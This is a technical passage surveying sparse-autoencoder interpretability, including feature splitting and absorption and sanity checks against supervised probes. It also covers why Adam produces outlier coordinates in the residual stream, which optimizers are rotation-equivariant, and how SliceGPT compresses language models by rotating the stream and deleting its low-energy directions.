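One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the entry's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. Setting the entry's strength to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE had no access to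 the model's predictions, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the direction.

To check whether typical entries were this clear, one of the researchers rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of each one's activity, not just those with the highest activity. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The median for the dictionary's entries was 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

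An automated test covered more cases. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each entry or neuron, then used the explanation to predict which tokens the entry or neuron made more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These ratings apply only to the part of the MLP's activations that the dictionary captured. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the MLP. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

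### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether this would work in a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the network. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

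Many entries were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to many kinds of errors in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

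The residual stream has no neurons in the usual sense, so Templeton and colleagues compared the dictionary entries with the MLP neurons in all earlier layers. For 82% of the entries they tested, no neuron had a correlation with the entry above 0.3. In an automated comparison of 100 random entries and 100 random neurons, the entries were again easier to explain on average.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Growing the dictionary was also wasteful, as 65% of the entries in the largest one were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

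### Deleting one feature among several

There are two ways to delete a feature that an SAE has found. One is to subtract its contribution, which is its strength times its direction. If "rock" and "scissors" are both present at strength 1, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Subtracting "scissors" gives (0.5, 0.87), which is "rock". If the strength is right, this removes one feature without changing the other, but the layer still has two dimensions.

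The other way is to project the direction out, which removes everything that lies along it. "Scissors" lies along the horizontal axis, so this sets the first coordinate to zero for every input. The layer then needs only one number, although whether the surrounding matrices can shrink too depends on what sits next to them. But the deletion also changes the other two features:

| Feature | Before | After |
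|---|---|---|
| Rock | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| Paper | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
| Scissors | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

"Rock" and "paper" keep 0.87 of their length but now point in opposite directions. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel, whereas before the deletion they summed to (1, 0). Later layers therefore receive the same input when both are present as when neither is. Projecting out "rock" as well would remove "paper" completely, because the "rock" and "scissors" directions span the plane.

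The damage depends on how much the directions overlap. Ivanov and colleagues place two more features, "heads" and "tails", at opposite ends of a third axis. Deleting "scissors" doesn't affect them, but deleting "heads" also deletes "tails". In a layer with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of features can be nearly perpendicular. A feature whose dot product with the deleted direction is 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its length. These small losses can still add up if one deletes many directions.

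Ivanov and colleagues add that some overlap between features is meaningful. Two unrelated features that rarely occur together may share dimensions only to save space, whereas the days of the week may share a plane because their cyclic order matters. A dictionary lists the directions in both cases but doesn't record why they overlap.

Overlap complicates interpretation as well as deletion. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the unwanted connections it creates as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behavior in general, rather than on one example.

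### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary's entries keep changing as it gets larger. If a layer had one true list of features, a large enough dictionary should find it, and a larger one should add nothing. The one-layer model's 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

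Bricken and colleagues do not think this feature splitting is a serious problem. They suggest that a small dictionary summarizes a finer set of features, so the exact number of entries matters less than one might expect.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries do more than split the entries of smaller ones. They added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some entries reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others repeated what the smaller dictionary already had, and some of these combined several of its entries. For instance, an entry for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

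The sparsity penalty encourages dictionary entries that combine features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular features, each present at strength 1. Two separate entries need a total strength of 2, but a single "blue square" entry along the diagonal rebuilds the same vector with a strength of only 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, a large dictionary may therefore learn nine combinations instead of six simple features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible but means giving up on finding a single correct list of features.

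Absorption is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S. It failed on the word "short", where an entry specific to that word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction included some of the "starts with S" direction, so the SAE could use one entry where it would otherwise need two. When the researchers removed that part, deleting the "short" entry no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

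Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy SAE with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with S". They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent, and deleting the "starts with S" entry would leave that information in place for "short". Some newer designs organize entries into levels, from general to specific.

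### What a good reconstruction shows

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also contain features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that much of this error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and that this portion shrinks as the dictionary grows. To edit one dictionary entry without adding the error to their results, researchers can compute how the edit changes the reconstruction and add only that change to the original activation, which leaves the unexplained part as it was.

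A more serious problem is that a dictionary can rebuild activations well with the wrong entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

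When all the features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. But it used the correct k, which nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, in which the number of active features varied. A top-k SAE's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 at detecting concepts with a few entries, where normal SAEs scored 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72 at targeted edits. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

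The result is less damning than it sounds for the mildest restriction, which still gave each direction a lot of freedom by letting it turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. In a space of about 2,300 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature, so turning it 37 degrees toward a feature raises their cosine similarity to about 0.6.

Another control is to train SAEs on language models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and could make little sense of what the SAE found, apart from entries for single tokens. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs received similar average automated scores in several settings, whether the language model was trained or had random weights. These scores may miss differences that are obvious to a person reading the examples.

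### Comparisons with supervised methods

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, either on a model's activations or on the strengths of selected SAE entries. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from only the activation probes and then from both kinds.

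Under normal conditions, the SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average result on new test data. They gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. The SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

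A similar gap appears when researchers try to control a model's behavior. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark that measures how well researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE entries scored 42.3. The two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

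These tasks favor supervised methods, because the researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried tasks of this kind, such as finding mistakes in data sets. The SAEs found problems, but simpler methods then found them too.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the failures of SAEs to their one-pass encoder, not to the idea of sparse features. In its toy example, an SAE could not recover the features from a combination not seen in training, even when trained with the correct answers, while sparse coding recovered all of them. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when features outnumbered dimensions, for much the same reason that no single encoder vector can read "rock" correctly in every case.

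Bricken and colleagues considered such stronger methods in 2023 but decided against them. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the language model could plausibly read out whatever the SAE can. A slow search for each input might recover features that are present in the activations but that the language model cannot use.

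## The residual stream: axes that training makes special

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in a transformer's architecture. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's, a result Elhage and colleagues discuss in their 2023 study of the stream. If training ignored the axes too, every coordinate would look much like any other.

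These outliers make compression harder. Quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to a small set of evenly spaced levels, and the largest value determines the spacing. With 15 levels between −20 and 20, the levels are almost 3 apart, so every value between about −1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero. A single coordinate at 20 can erase most of the information in the others.

Elhage and colleagues asked why the outliers lie along the axes. A model may benefit from using a few very long feature vectors, but if no axes were special, these vectors should be spread over all the coordinates.

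### Measuring whether the axes are special

They studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. Since the cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured the kurtosis across the coordinates of each activation vector. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 (excess kurtosis subtracts 3).

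A stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. Drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length one gives a random direction. If each feature has a direction of this kind, the activation vector is a weighted sum of Gaussian lists, so its coordinates are also Gaussian. If 999 of 1,000 coordinates come from a standard Gaussian and the last one equals 20, that single outlier raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 83.

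The trained model's activations scored far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, the score fell to almost exactly 3. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so the high score came from how the activations lined up with the axes.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

One possible cause was layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. The standard version depends on the axes in two ways. It subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with a single factor for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was at least as high.

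The other possible cause of the special axes was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated a trained model's stream and adjusted all the matrices to match. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by much less than it differs between models trained from different random seeds.

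Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations. In the first, every block applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back, so the blocks shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two blocks shared axes. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

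With the shared rotation, though, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks computed in. With separate rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. A single block can apparently favor its axes a little, but large outliers arise only when many blocks work in the same coordinates.

That left Adam, the optimizer used to train the models, as the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and an unknown mechanism could also have been involved.

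### How Adam depends on the axes

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step of −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Rotating the coordinates rotates the gradient and the step with them, so training follows the same path.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. Its step is

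−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually small gets a proportionally larger step. Like ReLU, the squaring doesn't commute with rotation. For example, squaring the coordinates of (3, 1) gives (9, 1), which a 45-degree turn takes to (5.66, 7.07). Turning first gives (1.41, 2.83), whose squares are (2, 8).

Adam's steps therefore also depend on the choice of coordinates. At the first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so Adam keeps little more than the sign of each coordinate. For the gradient (3, 1), it moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, let Adam take its step, and rotate back, it moves along (1.41, 0) instead. SGD moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

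This explains how Adam can favor the axes, but not why a few coordinates grow so large. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) gives part of the answer. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The squared entries of XXᵀ, which holds the dot products between inputs, have the same sum as the squared entries of XᵀX, which holds the dot products between coordinates. If a layer represents all its inputs in much the same way, the first sum is large, so the second is too. That requires some coordinates to be much more active than others, or different coordinates to be strongly correlated.

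Rotating the stream doesn't change XXᵀ, so the similarity of the inputs fixes the total, and the choice of axes only determines how much of it appears as outliers rather than as correlations between coordinates. In one model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most similar inputs (an average correlation that peaked above 0.8) also had the worst outliers. He and colleagues acknowledge that this link is not a full proof, because the correlations between coordinates could have accounted for the whole increase.

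### Changing the optimizer

In a small, direct test of this explanation, researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD. The model's excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, cites this result as evidence that outliers are an avoidable product of the optimizer.

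SGD trains very differently from Adam, so comparing them changes more than the treatment of the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the axes with a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. In a 130-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, barely changed (26.6 and 26.8).

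But OrthoAdam worked only together with the kind of normalization that uses one learned factor for all coordinates. The kurtosis in the four combinations was:

| Optimizer | One factor per coordinate | One factor for all |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 230.4 | 140.0 |
| OrthoAdam | 380.9 | 3.0 |

In this model, either source of axis dependence was enough to produce outliers, which weakens the earlier argument by elimination. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers after changing the normalization, so the separate factors weren't necessary. But Adam could have produced those outliers, so the result doesn't rule out that the factors can produce them too.

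All four models in the table also used a modified softmax. Softmax is the function that divides an attention head's attention among the tokens, and the modified version lets a head give almost no attention to any of them. With the ordinary softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam went back up to 323. This is puzzling, since softmax acts across tokens and doesn't treat any coordinate of the stream differently from the others. In a longer run, most of the remaining effect was on the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens. In a model built like Llama 2, however, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax made almost no difference for any token, so rotating Adam's coordinates doesn't always remove the outliers by itself.

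A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 361 with Muon alone. To save computation, they also tried using Adam for just the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and excess kurtosis rose to 1,575.

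They removed the outliers by adding a single normalization factor and a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings over all coordinates. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04, and the average score on ten benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. They then trained such a model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared.

He and colleagues had more success changing only the optimizer. They used SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. Their version of kurtosis compares each coordinate's typical activity across many inputs, and equals 1 when all coordinates are equally active. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard layer normalization, SOAP reduced this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and also improved perplexity. Keeping Adam but removing the normalization layers also kept peak kurtosis below 10 at 7 billion parameters, whereas the standard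 design averaged more than 600.

The choice of optimizer may matter less late in a model's development. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. Across all these experiments, Adam is a major cause of outliers but not the only one, and how much it contributes depends on the rest of the design.

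### Which optimizers ignore the axes

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies the same weakness of Adam in a simpler setting, where one can prove which optimizers have it. Suppose a model uses two matrices U and V only through their product W = UVᵀ. Multiplying both by an orthogonal matrix Q changes their entries but not their product, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. An optimizer is equivariant if runs started from (U, V) and (UQ, VQ) have the same W at every step.

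For optimizers that use only the current gradient G, Singh gives an exact test. The optimizer is equivariant if and only if one can write its update as

H(GGᵀ) G

where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. One half of this is easy to check. Rotating the gradient to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so H stays the same and the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ, which is the old update with the same rotation. No fixed nonlinear function that acts on one entry at a time can pass. Optimizers with a memory need a separate argument, but they pass if everything they store either stays the same or rotates along with the gradient.

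Gradient descent passes this test, as do scalar-Adam, Muon and Shampoo. Scalar-Adam replaces Adam's separate running estimate of gradient size for each weight with one estimate shared by all weights. Muon averages recent gradients and sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches along its main directions, so rotation doesn't affect them. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices built from past gradients, and these matrices rotate with the gradients. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor fail because they apply a nonlinear operation to each coordinate separately.

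Singh then tested whether this affects what the optimizers learn. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (a sum of three matrices, each a column times a row). Each optimizer was given 462 random weighted sums of the matrix's 1,600 entries. That is twice the 231 numbers needed to specify a rank-3 matrix, but infinitely many matrices of higher rank fit the same data. All nine optimizers fitted the data almost perfectly, but they found different matrices. The error below is the distance from the hidden matrix divided by the hidden matrix's size, averaged over three runs.

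| Optimizer | Equivariant | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 |

The two groups don't overlap in any run, but equivariance accounts for only part of the gap. Starting from tiny weights, gradient descent learns the strongest components of the matrix first, which favors low-rank solutions. Adam takes large steps in weak coordinates, which disturbs that order. Singh built an equivariant version of Adam that shares a step size within each row but lets it differ between rows. Its error was 0.46, so restoring equivariance closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

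There are exceptions in both directions. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes tested, and signum recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Another equivariant method that Singh designed had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. The test predicts whether rotated starts lead to the same answer, not how good that answer is.

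Transformers contain the same symmetry. An attention head compares two tokens with activation vectors x and y by computing xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, so rotating W_Q and W_K together does not change the result. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two transformers in each pair initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside every head. As a control, other pairs started with a tiny random difference in their weights.

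Under Adam, the rotated pairs separated about 10,000 times as much as the control pairs at the first step. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% of their size. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the control pairs. Under Muon, both the rotated and control pairs drifted apart later, which suggests that rounding errors caused the drift.

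This rotation is related to a rotation of the residual stream, but it takes place inside a single head and involves only two matrices, whereas rotating the stream involves every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Singh also didn't measure outliers. The experiment confirms that Adam depends on coordinates that make no difference to the model's function, but it doesn't show how that dependence creates a few large coordinates in the stream.

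### Large values, features and meanings

Three claims about the residual stream are distinct: that some axes have unusually large values, that features lie along the axes, and that a person can understand what an axis represents. Concluding from the evidence above that the residual stream has neurons worth reading conflates them.

The evidence for the first is strong, at least in models trained with Adam and standard normalization, but it has little bearing on the second. A coordinate that equals 20 for every input raises the kurtosis as much as in the earlier example, but it carries no information about the text, so it can't represent a feature that is present in only some inputs. Conversely, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a stream could have special axes and still have a kurtosis of 3 if the strengths of its features happened to be Gaussian.

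The outliers look somewhat like that constant coordinate. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature. *S2D* argues that a layer's strongest directions, which usually mix many neurons, carry meaning, but that their extreme size is mostly an artifact of the optimizer.

De Varda and colleagues provide better evidence for the second claim. In their comparison, language models' own axes fell between random axes and the best rotation, which suggests that features are only partly aligned with the axes. Testing the third claim would take something like the rotation test on AlexNet, with people or an automated method rating the stream's coordinates before and after a rotation. The optimizer experiments can't settle it because they measured sizes and performance.

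An outlier coordinate may not be safe to delete even if it carries no feature. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the single value of 20 accounts for over a quarter of the vector's squared length. Normalization divides by the vector's length, so deleting the outlier would make all the other normalized coordinates about 18% larger, and one would have to adjust the next matrix to compensate. Rotating the stream avoids the choice between keeping and deleting single coordinates, and it is also the first step in removing whole directions from the stream.

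### Special directions that are not axes

In a 2026 forum post, Guda looks for a different kind of privilege in the residual stream. To choose the next token, a language model compares the stream's final vector with one stored vector per token. Guda removes the direction of the predicted token's stored vector from the stream, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across a set of prompts. The first group, which contains the few directions with the most variation, had about four effective dimensions on a set of short questions, and this number didn't grow with the model's width.

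To test what these groups do, Guda scrambled each one with a random rotation about 70% of the way through the network while models were generating text. Scrambling the first group changed the first token in 64% of cases and led the model to a different kind of response in 42%. After scrambling the second group, models usually repeated several tokens of their original answer before diverging, and they switched to a different kind of response in only 9% of cases. Scrambling 12 random directions left the output unchanged for about 23 tokens on average.

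The post covers 18 models and Guda has released the code, but some results are less surprising than Guda suggests. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of 90 degrees apart. Guda finds it striking that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but these are if anything more aligned than chance. The scrambling test is also biased toward the first group. That group has the most variation, so rotating it moves the activations further than rotating 12 random directions does. A fairer control would change the activations by the same amount. But variation can't be the whole explanation, because scrambling a third group with less variation than the second had much the same effect as scrambling the second.

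Guda also asks what a direction should have to do before researchers call it privileged. Rotation shows how the two uses of the word differ. If one rotates a finished model's stream and adjusts its matrices, the outliers that Elhage and colleagues studied spread out over all the coordinates, but Guda's directions rotate with everything else and have the same effects as before. A stream with no special axes could therefore still have directions that matter more than others.

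## SliceGPT: deleting directions instead of neurons

A neuron is easy to delete because it has its own row in one matrix and its own column in the next, but a direction that mixes many neurons has neither. SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, therefore first rotates the residual stream so that the directions it will delete become axes.

### When deleting a direction makes a matrix smaller

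Suppose a layer computes Wx, and we want to remove a direction v of length one from x. The part of x along v is (v · x)v, so removing it leaves (I − vvᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. We can build this into the weights by replacing W with W(I − vvᵀ). For example, if W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and v is (0.71, −0.71), the new matrix has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 3.5). Its output depends only on the sum of the two inputs, not their difference. But the matrix still has four entries and takes two numbers as input, so removing the direction hasn't reduced storage or computation.

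To make the matrix smaller, we have to rotate the input so that v becomes the second axis. The new coordinates are the dot products of x with (0.71, 0.71) and with v, and the matrix becomes WQᵀ, with rows (2.12, −0.71) and (4.95, −0.71). Its second column multiplies only the coordinate along v, so we can delete that column and keep a matrix with two entries.

The smaller matrix works only if its input is already rotated. If x comes from another matrix, x = Az, one can replace A with QA and delete its second row, so both matrices shrink. If the rotation can't be merged into anything before W, the network has to store it as an extra matrix, which may add more entries than the deletion removes. For a square matrix of width d, keeping 75% of the directions this way takes two matrices of 0.75d² entries each, or 1.5d² in total, compared with d² originally. The total falls below d² only if one deletes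 more than half of the directions.

So deleting a direction shrinks the network when the operations on both sides can absorb the rotation that turns the direction into an axis.

### Why the residual stream meets this condition

Between one block's output matrix and the next block's input matrix, the residual stream goes through an addition and a normalization. Addition commutes with rotation, since Qx + Qy = Q(x + y). The normalization in many current models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, up to a constant. A rotation doesn't change the length, so

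RMSNorm(Qx) = Q · RMSNorm(x)

For example, normalizing (3, 1) to length one gives (0.95, 0.32), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.45, 0.89). Rotating first gives (1.41, 2.83), which has the same length as (3, 1) and also normalizes to (0.45, 0.89).

The blocks contain nonlinearities, but the rotation never reaches them. Write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ stands for the MLP's nonlinearity or for the attention operation. If one replaces W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out, the block's response to a rotated input is

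QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x)

The input matrix undoes the rotation before σ acts, and the output matrix applies it again. Adjusting the embeddings and the final matrix in the same way gives a network with different weights and the same predictions. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) call this property computational invariance in *SliceGPT*.

Some older models use standard layer normalization, whose mean subtraction and separate learned factors don't commute with rotation. Both steps are linear, so Ashkboos and colleagues move them into the neighboring matrices. The subtraction goes into the embeddings and every output matrix, so everything written to the stream already has a mean of zero. The learned factors go into the next input matrix. Only the division by length remains, and the model's output is unchanged.

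In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model 25 times with 13 different rotations inserted partway through the stream. The choice of basis made no difference to quality, as in the earlier experiments with fixed rotations.

The neurons inside an MLP don't meet the condition. Deleting a direction that mixes them requires rotating the output of σ. The output matrix could absorb the inverse rotation, but the input matrix couldn't absorb the rotation itself, because σ doesn't commute with it. Deleting anything other than whole neurons inside the MLP therefore adds an extra matrix to the network, whereas any direction can be deleted from the residual stream without one.

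### Choosing directions by their energy

SliceGPT deletes the directions along which the activations are smallest on average. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over many activation vectors x, which is called the second-moment matrix. The average squared size of the activations along a unit direction u, or their energy in that direction, is uᵀCu. Suppose a stream with two coordinates has

C = [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]]

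The total energy is the sum of the diagonal, 10.1. Deleting either coordinate loses 5.05, half the total. The off-diagonal entries are large because the two coordinates are nearly always similar, so their difference has little energy. The energy is 10 along (0.71, 0.71) and 0.1 along (0.71, −0.71). Deleting the second direction loses only about 1% of the total.

| Deleted direction | Energy lost | Share of total |
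|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 5.05 | 50% |
| Second coordinate | 5.05 | 50% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 10 | 99% |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.1 | 1% |

These two diagonals are the eigenvectors of C, and their energies are its eigenvalues. SliceGPT finds them by principal component analysis, but without subtracting the mean first. Deleting the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues loses the least energy possible for any deletion of k directions.

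The gain from rotating depends on how unevenly the energy in C is spread across directions. If every direction had the same energy, rotating would not help, and deleting any quarter of the directions would lose a quarter of the energy.

### The procedure, block by block

Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation for the whole network. They found that the activations at different blocks didn't line up, so a direction with little energy at one block could have a lot at another. They therefore compute a separate rotation for each block:

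1. Convert layer normalization to RMSNorm, if necessary.
2. Run sample text through the model and compute C from the normalized activations before the block.
3. Rotate to the eigenvectors of C, in order of decreasing energy, and merge the rotation into the neighboring matrices.
4. Delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of those matrices.
5. Move to the next block, using activations from the network as modified so far.

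Separate rotations create a problem in the skip connection, which carries the stream around a block and adds it to the block's output. The stream enters in the coordinates of Q₁ but must leave in those of Q₂, the next block's rotation. The skip connection has no matrix that could absorb this change of coordinates, so SliceGPT adds one, Q₂Q₁ᵀ, and deletes rows and columns from it too.

These transition matrices offset some of the savings. In Llama-2 7B, the stream has 4,096 coordinates and each layer has about 202 million weights. Deleting 25% of the coordinates leaves about 152 million weights, but the layer's two transition matrices, each 3,072 by 3,072, add 19 million. The layer ends up about 16% smaller. Its MLP still has all 11,008 neurons, each with fewer incoming and outgoing weights.

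The rotations also have to be accurate. When Ashkboos and colleagues computed the eigenvectors in single precision instead of double, the perplexity of Llama-2 70B at 25% slicing rose from 4.89 to 7.01.

### How much slicing costs

As a baseline, Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to delete the rows or columns with the smallest norms, without rotating anything. Perplexity rose into the thousands after they removed just a few columns, so they dropped the comparison. With SliceGPT, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose far less:

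| Model | Unpruned | 10% sliced | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 27.64 | 29.34 | 34.26 | 37.74 | 43.98 |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.68 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 4.60 | 5.05 |

The striking contrast with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the baseline differed from SliceGPT in its deletion criterion as well as its axes. It ranked columns by the size of their weights and ignored the activations. A fairer control would keep the original axes and delete the coordinates with the least energy.

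Larger models lost less, and OPT models lost much less than Llama-2 models. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the second difference to the eigenvalues, which are closer together in Llama-2 7B than in OPT 6.7B, so fewer of Llama-2 7B's directions can be deleted with little loss.

Newer models may be even harder to compress this way. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) tested SliceGPT at 25% on two generations of Llama. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 7.50 for Llama-2 7B and from 6.24 to 13.73 for Llama 3.1 8B.

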